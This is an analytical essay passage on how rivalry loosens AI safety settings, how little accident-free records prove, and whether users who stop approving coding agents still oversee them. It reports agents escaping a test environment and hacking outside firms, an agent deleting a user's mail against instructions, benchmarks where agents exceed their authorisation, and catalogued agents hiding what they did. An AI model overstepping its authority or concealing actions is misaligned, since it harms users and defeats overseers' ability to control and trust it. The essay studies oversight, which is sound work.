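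It may well happen in AI development. But any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and several can make it at once. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race itself. He told Axios, for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

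Ten months before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that the company may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

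These conditions make unannounced loosening less likely. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because several companies could each decide that their own adjustment added little to a danger others had already created. Even if each then stayed slightly more careful than the least careful company, all of them could end up far looser than they began. The clause allows OpenAI to make such an adjustment but does not show that it has made one.

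### Rivals asking for a limit

Employees of the leading AI companies described this problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

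The published text lists 1,171 employees, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher number. The employees included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that going slower would give people time to make the technology go well, but that no actor was willing to stop alone.

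Besides competition, a security incident also contributed to the change of mood. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had affected him viscerally. He later said that the industry might have to pace development. Cook and Rasmussen's model suggests that the safety line would tighten after such a scare.

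On September 12, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could make AI's risks more acute, and that developers must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him within nine hours.

Competitors who rarely agree had endorsed a common limit, as one would expect from the illustration. But they may also have had a less flattering motive, since operators who fear that lawmakers will impose 0.2 have a good reason to propose 0.5 themselves. Berkowitz notes that publicly supporting safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

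David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that refusing would show they only wanted regulation that favoured them. This is a poor test of sincerity, because an operator can want a shared limit and still have good reason not to go first. In the illustration, an operator that moves alone from 0.75 to 0.5 loses a third of its earnings. Slowing down alone is stronger evidence of sincerity, and Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out voluntary steps by Anthropic alongside his proposed principles for legislation.

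Some critics want a much stricter limit than the companies do. Amodei wrote in September that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because Chinese projects outside the agreement would otherwise overtake them. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

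This looks like the disagreement between 0.5 and 0.2, but it doesn't show that the companies prefer a looser limit because other people would bear the harm. The two sides in the illustration agree about every number, whereas Amodei and Lifland disagree about the facts, including how long it will take to learn how to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei also gives great weight to the diseases AI could cure, and these benefits would go mostly to people outside his company.

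### What would reverse the result

Full liability would solve the problem for a lone operator. If courts made the operator pay for all the harm its agent caused, s would be 1 and the operator would choose 0.2. Two rivals under the same rule would choose 0.3, and expected harm would still be 2.25 times the level at 0.2, because each would still be rewarded for beating the other. Courts would have to charge each of them about 1.6 times the harm to bring both down to 0.2. In practice, an operator may pay less than the full harm because victims may not know, or be able to prove, that an agent was responsible.

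Customers could also reward caution. Suppose that, besides competing with its rival, each operator loses customers worth k for every unit of looseness. Each operator then chooses a looseness of (3 − k)/4. At k = 1, this loss cancels the reward for being looser than the rival, and both operators return to 0.5. They choose 0.2 only when k reaches 2.2.

This works only if customers can tell who is careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which two teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team earns nothing in a round if someone exposes it. An unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, a team would earn more on average by working unsafely as long as the chance of exposure was below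 one in six. The prize would make unsafe work profitable at higher chances of exposure too.

When Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Anthropic also rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts, according to Axios. The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, which is easy for newspapers to report. An agent's settings are much harder for the public to see, so a firm that loosens them may not lose any customers until something goes wrong.

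The remaining possibility is that an accident ruins the firm, so that it loses more than the harm it caused. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and a related experiment use a game built on this risk. In the paper's version, two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development advances a company 1.5 times as fast, but the company can lose everything it has earned, including the prize.

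*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how high the risk of ruin must be for safety to be a stable choice, assuming each company is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies earn 59 points each, while a company that is unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it survives, so safety is stable only if the chance of ruin is at least 51.5%. Above about 92%, safety is the only stable choice. Between those two thresholds, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

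In that middle range, reassurance can change the outcome even if there is no penalty. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, which he said "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Reassurance would not help the two operators in the earlier illustration, because each gains by moving to 0.75 even if it is sure the other will stay at 0.5.

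The robotaxi company Cruise shows how severe the consequences of one accident can be. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

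General Motors blamed the closure on growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably not the only cause. Cruise's dealings with regulators also made the consequences of the accident worse. There is no evidence that Cruise had loosened the setting involved, because cars pull over after a collision as a precaution. The case shows that a robotaxi firm can lose far more than it would owe one victim, but not that this danger makes other firms cautious. Waymo made its own cars more assertive in 2025 even after its main rival in San Francisco collapsed, perhaps because it believed it could do so safely.

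The threat of ruin also does little to deter a firm that expects to fail anyway. In the race experiment, falling behind drove players toward unsafe development. A small company with few assets has a similar reason to gamble, even under full liability. If the company is worth $2 million and its agent does $50 million of damage to other people's records, the company can lose at most 4% of that amount.

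## What a record without accidents shows

Even an operator that would pay for every accident has to estimate how likely one is. Its main evidence is usually its own record, which in most cases contains no accidents. A short calculation shows how much a programmer can learn about the risk from running a coding agent for 750 sessions without an accident.

### The rule of three

Assume that every session has the same chance p of an accident and that sessions don't affect each other. The chance of n sessions in a row without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This gets smaller as p rises, and it falls to 5% when

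(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n sessions without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n sessions in a row without an accident would happen less than one time in 20.

After 750 sessions without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3/750, or 1 in 250. The programmer can reasonably rule out a rate of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 300. At ten sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 300 would mean an accident about once every 30 working days.

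| True accident rate | Chance of 750 clean sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 250 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The record is weak evidence of which of the last three rows is true. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 people each run 750 sessions, about 72 will have at least one accident. The other 928 will see nothing go wrong, and each may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

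Whether a bound of 1 in 250 is low enough depends on how much time an accident takes to deal with. Suppose a looser setting saves 10 minutes a session. If an accident takes 40 hours to repair, loosening saves time overall as long as accidents happen less than once in 240 sessions, and 720 clean sessions at the looser setting would be enough to show that. If an accident destroys customer records and takes 2,000 hours to deal with, accidents must happen less than once in 12,000 sessions. The operator would then need 36,000 clean sessions, or about ten years at ten a day.

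### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to that distance, but the software changed along the way, and the miles would meet the standard only if nobody had died.

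By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet whose death rate really was 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Safer cars are harder to assess because they have fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

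A car may be safe even if nobody has proved it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that nobody may be able to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until many of them are on the roads. An operator that demanded statistical proof before loosening any setting might never loosen one, and Kalra and Paddock warn that delaying a safer car would needlessly prolong the risks of human driving.

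The 95% confidence level is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the upper bound on the accident rate after n sessions without an accident is about 0.7/n, or roughly 1 in 1,100 for 750 sessions. The lower confidence level may be reasonable for a programmer who can restore any deleted file from a backup.

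An accident-free record is rarely the only evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a safety researcher argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. It is then more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. If an operator thinks a coding agent's accident rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 sessions or 1 in 10,000, 750 sessions without an accident raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 66%. An operator with good reasons to start at 90% ends at 95%, and most of its confidence comes from those reasons, such as the agent's design and earlier tests.

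### When the record comes from different conditions

A record gathered with approval prompts on reflects both the agent's behavior and the decisions of the programmer who answers the prompts. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive command once in 500 sessions, and the programmer refuses 95% of those commands. Accidents then happen once in 10,000 sessions, so the record is probably clean after 750 sessions. If the programmer now turns the prompts off, the accident rate rises to 1 in 500, and the chance of getting through the next 750 sessions without an accident is only 22%.

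A programmer who counts only accidents ignores the refusals, which would have been a better guide. The first 750 sessions would have included about 1.4 refusals on average, each preventing an accident that the looser setting would have allowed.

An agent's work can change while its settings stay the same. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that an open-source agent called OpenClaw had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The agent started deleting mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

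The real inbox was much bigger than the test one. The agent apparently lost the rule about waiting for approval when it compressed the mail to fit into the model's working memory. Those weeks of good behaviour were evidence about small inboxes, but if the inbox's size caused the failure, ten times as many sessions on the test inbox might not have revealed it.

Developers also replace the models inside their agents. If the model changed after 600 of the 750 clean sessions, only the last 150 used the current one, and the bound from those alone is 1 in 50. Ignoring the other 600 is too strict if the two models behave alike, but the operator needs evidence that they do.

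A good record on small failures also does not show that large ones are rare. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet must drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that it matches the human crash rate. The equivalent distance is 3.9 million miles for injuries and 275 million for deaths. They cite a study of Google's early driverless cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles. The study found that the cars might have fewer crashes that only damaged property than human drivers do, but the data supported no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

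Mild and severe failures can also have different causes. An agent that rarely makes coding mistakes may still confuse a test database with a live one. If its small mistakes become rarer after an update, that alone is weak evidence that it is less likely to wipe the live database.

### Why a lucky escape can encourage risk

Near misses, in which luck helps to prevent a failure, happen more often than accidents and so provide extra evidence, but people tend to find them reassuring.

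Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to a success, some to a near miss and some to a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager who failed. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA had similarly counted flights that returned safely with eroded O-rings as successes.

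Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change people's own choices. In one experiment, two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. Across this second set of studies, near-miss information led people to choose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily judge failure to be less likely. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that the feeling of risk comes from mental associations, while the probability estimate comes from applying rules. If so, showing operators the correct accident rate may not make them more careful.

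Expertise doesn't seem to help much. Newswise describes two later studies in which Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested both members of the public and professional risk experts. Participants who had had a near miss with flooding chose less flood insurance than the others, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate for the next one.

Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, partly defends this reaction. Safety professionals usually know that a practice occasionally leads to an accident, so they treat each near miss as a warning. Other people may not know how often it does, so they can rationally treat each near miss as some evidence that the practice is less dangerous than it looks.

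The rule of three shows a limit to that reasoning. Suppose a team sees 20 near misses and no accidents in 750 sessions. By the rule, at most about 3 in 20 such near misses turn into accidents. Since near misses occur in 20 of 750 sessions, the bound on accidents is 20/750 × 3/20, or 3/750, which is the same bound the rule gives for 750 sessions without an accident. The near misses therefore give the team no further reason to feel safe. They do show that the danger keeps coming up, which the team could not have learned from a count of accidents.

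How people hear about a near miss also matters. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a hurricane experiment in which people who learned of an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned nothing. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks. This effect disappeared when the account included vivid negative details. According to Sandman, the same line of research found that people who hear that only luck prevented a disaster take about as many precautions as people who hear of no near miss, so even a well-written report may only prevent false reassurance.

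### How often agents exceed their authority

Some failures never enter the record because nobody notices them. If an agent deletes a few advertising emails without permission, their owner may never look for them. An operator that notices only half of all accidents has to double its upper bound on the accident rate, so 750 sessions with no recorded accidents support a bound of 1 in 125 instead of 1 in 250.

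Researchers can catch more overstepping by defining it beforehand and then checking everything the agent does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account. Every task could be completed without overstepping, but no technical restriction prevented it.

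Four models attempted the tasks, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, and a user who only checked that the work was done would have missed those oversteps.

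Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. This was not an experiment on consultation, so agents may just have asked more often in runs where they were less likely to overstep anyway. But if asking does help, a looser setting that discourages questions could make agents overstep more often as well as remove a check on them.

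The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations known to tempt agents, and the tasks were short, with a limit of five minutes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Each of its 648 tasks offers the agent an attractive but forbidden shortcut, and the most capable models exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. (Its "drift" means overstepping by an agent, not the gradual loosening of a setting.)

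An agent with a rate this high can still have a clean record. If a tempting situation comes up once in 500 sessions and the agent oversteps in 19.2% of those situations, it oversteps about once in 2,600 sessions. Three-quarters of users who each ran 750 sessions would see no overstep, even if they checked every action.

Reports of real incidents have the opposite weakness. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. (These are separate from the 44 cases used by Zhang and colleagues.) METR found 18 of them in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its task and did something to hide what it had done. No agent effectively disabled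 a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The catalogue gives no total number of runs, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. If the incidents came from 44,000 runs, the rate would be 1 in 1,000, and if they came from 44 million, it would be 1 in a million. The selection is also uneven, because METR included only the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. An operator can use the catalogue to learn what kinds of failure are possible, but not how much to worry about each.

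### Evidence that would justify loosening

Combining many short records can make up for the shortness of each. Forty-eight programmers with 750 accident-free sessions each have 36,000 between them, which lowers the bound on the accident rate to 1 in 12,000 sessions. That would be low enough for the operator who loses 2,000 hours to an accident, provided that the sessions used the looser setting and involved similar work.

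However, an average can hide a minority of operators with a much higher accident rate. If one operator in ten has an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 and the others have almost no accidents, the pooled rate is about 1 in 10,000. Whoever pools the records should therefore separate them by type of work. They should also include operators that stopped using the agent after an accident, or the pooled rate will be too low.

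A staged release produces evidence about the looser setting while limiting the damage. For example, a firm's 100 programmers might run 1,000 sessions a day, with a looser setting that causes an accident in 1 session out of 100. If everyone switches at once, the firm can expect ten accidents on the first day. If five programmers switch, it can expect one accident in two days, and can then switch them back. If those five have no accidents in 60 working days, their 3,000 sessions give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the accident rate, and the firm has some reason to let more people switch. It should choose the five at random, because volunteers may have easier work or be more careful. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for driverless cars for similar reasons, together with rules that regulators review and revise as results come in.

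This approach is less suitable if a single accident would be intolerable. The operator then needs earlier warnings, such as refused commands, actions that someone had to undo, and harmless oversteps. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped at similar rates whether the forbidden action caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). Harmless oversteps may therefore warn of harmful ones, at least when both happen because the agent misjudges what it is allowed to do.

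Someone still has to recognise these events as warnings. Design World reports that a study of NASA, co-authored by Brigham Young University business professor Peter Madsen, found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency and when leaders stressed the project's significance. A firm that loosens a setting to save time may therefore be less likely to notice the near misses that follow. Sandman advises anyone reporting a near miss to explain how often such events end in accidents, if known, and to stress how large a part luck played.

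Tests at the looser setting, in an isolated copy of the real system, can provide evidence much faster than ordinary use, because a tester can plant a dangerous situation in every run. If the agent handles 300 of these without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on its failure rate in such situations. If the operator estimates from its log of refusals that they arise in 1 session out of 500, the accident rate is probably below about 1 in 50,000. Establishing the same figure through ordinary use would take 150,000 sessions without an accident. An agent that oversteps in a fifth of dangerous situations would probably fail within the first few test runs, and the operator would lose no real data.

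The result is reliable only to the extent that the planted dangers resemble the real ones. Yue's test inbox was too small to reveal the problem. A better test would have used a copy of the full inbox and run long enough that the agent had to compress its instructions.

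## Whether people who loosen a setting keep watch

A programmer who turns off approval prompts can still watch a coding agent work and stop it if something looks wrong. Anthropic believes that experienced users of its coding agent tend to do this, replacing one form of oversight with another. Other researchers argue that the longer people work with agents, the less able they are to notice mistakes. If so, many users who stop approving actions no longer provide useful oversight.

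### What watching requires

An approval prompt halts the agent until someone answers, so the person only has to recognise a harmful action. A person who watches also has to be looking at the right moment and has to stop the agent before the damage is permanent. Let r be the share of harmful actions a person recognises when they see them, w the share that happen while they are looking, and t the share they can then stop in time. Someone who approves every action catches a share r of the harmful ones. Someone who watches catches

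w × r × t

If people recognise harmful actions equally well in both cases, watching an agent can't stop more of them than approving each action. But approval fatigue may make people recognise fewer when approving. In Anthropic's August test, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. A programmer who watches half the time, and can stop half of the harmful actions they recognise, would match that rate by recognising 54% of the harmful actions they see. Loosening could therefore improve oversight if people judge better without routine prompts.

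Keeping watch fails when the agent acts too fast or the person has too much to follow. Summer Yue knew that her agent was deleting her email but could not stop it from her phone. An engineer who runs four sessions at once can look closely at only one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that groups of agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene.

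### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of them involve software engineering. The API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents on Claude, covers more kinds of work. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. It could not link these into sessions or see whether a customer reviewed the work later. For privacy reasons, its researchers relied on Claude to classify the records rather than reading them.

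Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. At the time, auto mode did not yet exist, and manual approval was still the default.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Most turns are easy to follow, since the median lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest are getting longer. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes three months earlier.

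Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses regain the attention of users who have looked away. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not pause at the right moments.

On the API, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step is impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, so people would have time to undo most mistakes, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

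Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. It expects such a rule to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and would rather policymakers asked whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, because it sells Claude Code and API access and the rule would make both slower to use. Its August test supports the advice better than the February data do, because it shows how little people can catch when approval is routine.

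### Why interruptions are hard to interpret

An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but not that they prevented any harm. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. Experienced users let the agent continue without interruption in 91% of turns, and this count doesn't show whether they were watching during those turns.

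The number of interruptions also depends on how much goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise among experienced users as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, since the staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct and the experienced users may have taken on harder work. But the number of interruptions is a poor measure of vigilance unless it is compared with the number of turns that needed one.

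The change of setting alone could explain some of the rise in interruptions. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they auto-approve. If the share of auto-approved turns then rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, as Anthropic found. In that case, people who auto-approve do watch, but experience has not made them better at it. Anthropic's averages combine all interactive sessions, so they do not show whether the extra interruptions came from auto-approved sessions.

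The averages also don't show that the same people changed their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users stop using the product, 20 of the remaining 50 auto-approve, so the rate doubles to 40% without anyone changing a setting. The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusual. Anthropic included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day or more.

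The study does not compare how much harm occurred at each setting, so accidents could have risen along with the use of auto-approve. Anthropic also notes that software work is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test software before they release it. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

### The irony of automation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work or knows about the current situation. The operator still has to take over when something unusual happens, but is badly prepared to do so.

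A programmer whose agent has managed a database for a year, for example, may be out of practice at reading database commands. The programmer might then have a few seconds to judge whether a strange command will delete customer records. Mitchell and colleagues expect both w and r in the formula above to fall with long use. Anthropic suggests that r may rise, because experienced users have "more honed instincts" about when to step in.

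Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output of that kind, which is even harder to scrutinise.

The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is a 2026 study, co-written by Passi, of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would follow its plan or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. This suggests that their oversight was shallow, but not that it had got worse with use. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study about doctors losing skill after using AI in colonoscopies. But it was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, and finding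 abnormalities in a patient is a different job from supervising an agent. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is only distantly related to missing an agent's mistakes. None of these studies measures whether the same person catches fewer of an agent's errors after months of overseeing it.

In Anthropic's August test, testers who had already answered many prompts refused the dangerous command less often than the rest. That looks more like tiredness or habit than lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation for fatigue, but regular work without AI to keep skills up.

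They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point shows that overseeing an agent is harder than judging search results, but people do learn hard tasks. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which could be a sign that they are learning this one.

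The two sides partly agree on policy. Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues do not want people to approve every action, and approval fatigue is one of their main complaints. They would reserve approval for decisions that need human judgment, let people review finished pieces of work as a whole, and leave routine checks to software. Anthropic also wants developers to design products for oversight. The two sides disagree about how well users who no longer approve each action can watch the agent with the tools they have now.

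### When experts follow the agent

An experiment from October suggests that even people closely involved in the work may exercise less judgment than they think. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and recommended either expanding or ending it. They had to make four choices between defensible methods, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

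Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%, according to the paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. When the agent disagreed with a view an analyst already held, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026).

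Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake here. Serious flaws were also less common in analyses done with the agent (6%) than in those done without AI (55%). The experiment therefore does not show that experts would miss a harmful action.

The study shows that people's own accounts are a poor guide to how much they relied on an agent. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an operator asks programmers whether they still watch closely, their answers may be sincere but wrong. The setting was artificial, since the agent had instructions to argue for one side and the analysts were new to agriculture. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

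In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often chose to finish less and check the agent's work. This fits Anthropic's description of skilled users who step in, but Mitchell and colleagues expect long use to erode the expertise those users need.

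### What organisations can see

Someone who no longer approves an agent's actions may need a record to find out what it did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit everything an agent does. At least 21% must therefore have dropped some approvals without being able to audit every action. 84% said yes when asked more generally whether they could see how AI systems access their data and systems.

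Illumio, which published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*), sells security and so has an interest in finding that its customers lack control. Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers against logs. Although 76% reported an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, this doesn't show that the organisations that dropped approvals had more of them.

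Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that organisations intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes", because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. The organisations he describes start with loose settings, whereas the argument that loosening reflects learning assumes that operators start with strict settings and relax them with experience.

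A survey by Riverbed, another technology vendor, seems to conflict with that result. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), 77% require human approval. Both results could be true, since an organisation can drop approval for routine actions and keep it for others. But an approval requirement doesn't show how carefully people read the requests.

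### An experiment that could settle it

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of threats to X-ray scans. Because testers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share the overseer catches, which they can't do from a count of interruptions.

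A large firm could randomly assign 400 programmers either to approve each of an agent's actions or to auto-approve them and watch. About once a month, at a random moment, the test software would show each programmer a dangerous command that never runs. It would record whether programmers in the first group refused the command, and whether those on auto-approve interrupted before a real one would have done lasting damage. When the firm compares results, it should count anyone who later quits or switches as part of their original group.

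The firm would need about 390 planted errors at each setting to have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 40%. With 200 programmers per setting, the test would take two months, or somewhat longer because results from the same person are not independent. Running it for six months would also show whether people get better or worse at catching errors.

If the programmers who watch catch about as many errors as those who approve, and catch more in the sixth month than in the first, Anthropic's reading is right. If they catch far fewer from the start, auto-approve means a loss of oversight. If both groups catch fewer errors over time, that would support Mitchell and colleagues, and turning the prompts back on would not fix the decline. It is also quite likely, given the August test, that both groups will catch few errors throughout. Loosening would then remove little protection,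 because the person was providing little, and the operator would do better to rely on a sandbox or a reviewing model.

The August test was a partial version of this experiment, but it did not include people who auto-approved and watched, and it did not follow anyone for months. A longer test could also separate lost skill from lost attention. The firm could ask every programmer to search a log for errors as their only task, once at the beginning and once at the end. Programmers who still find the errors there but miss them in ordinary work have lost attention, not skill.

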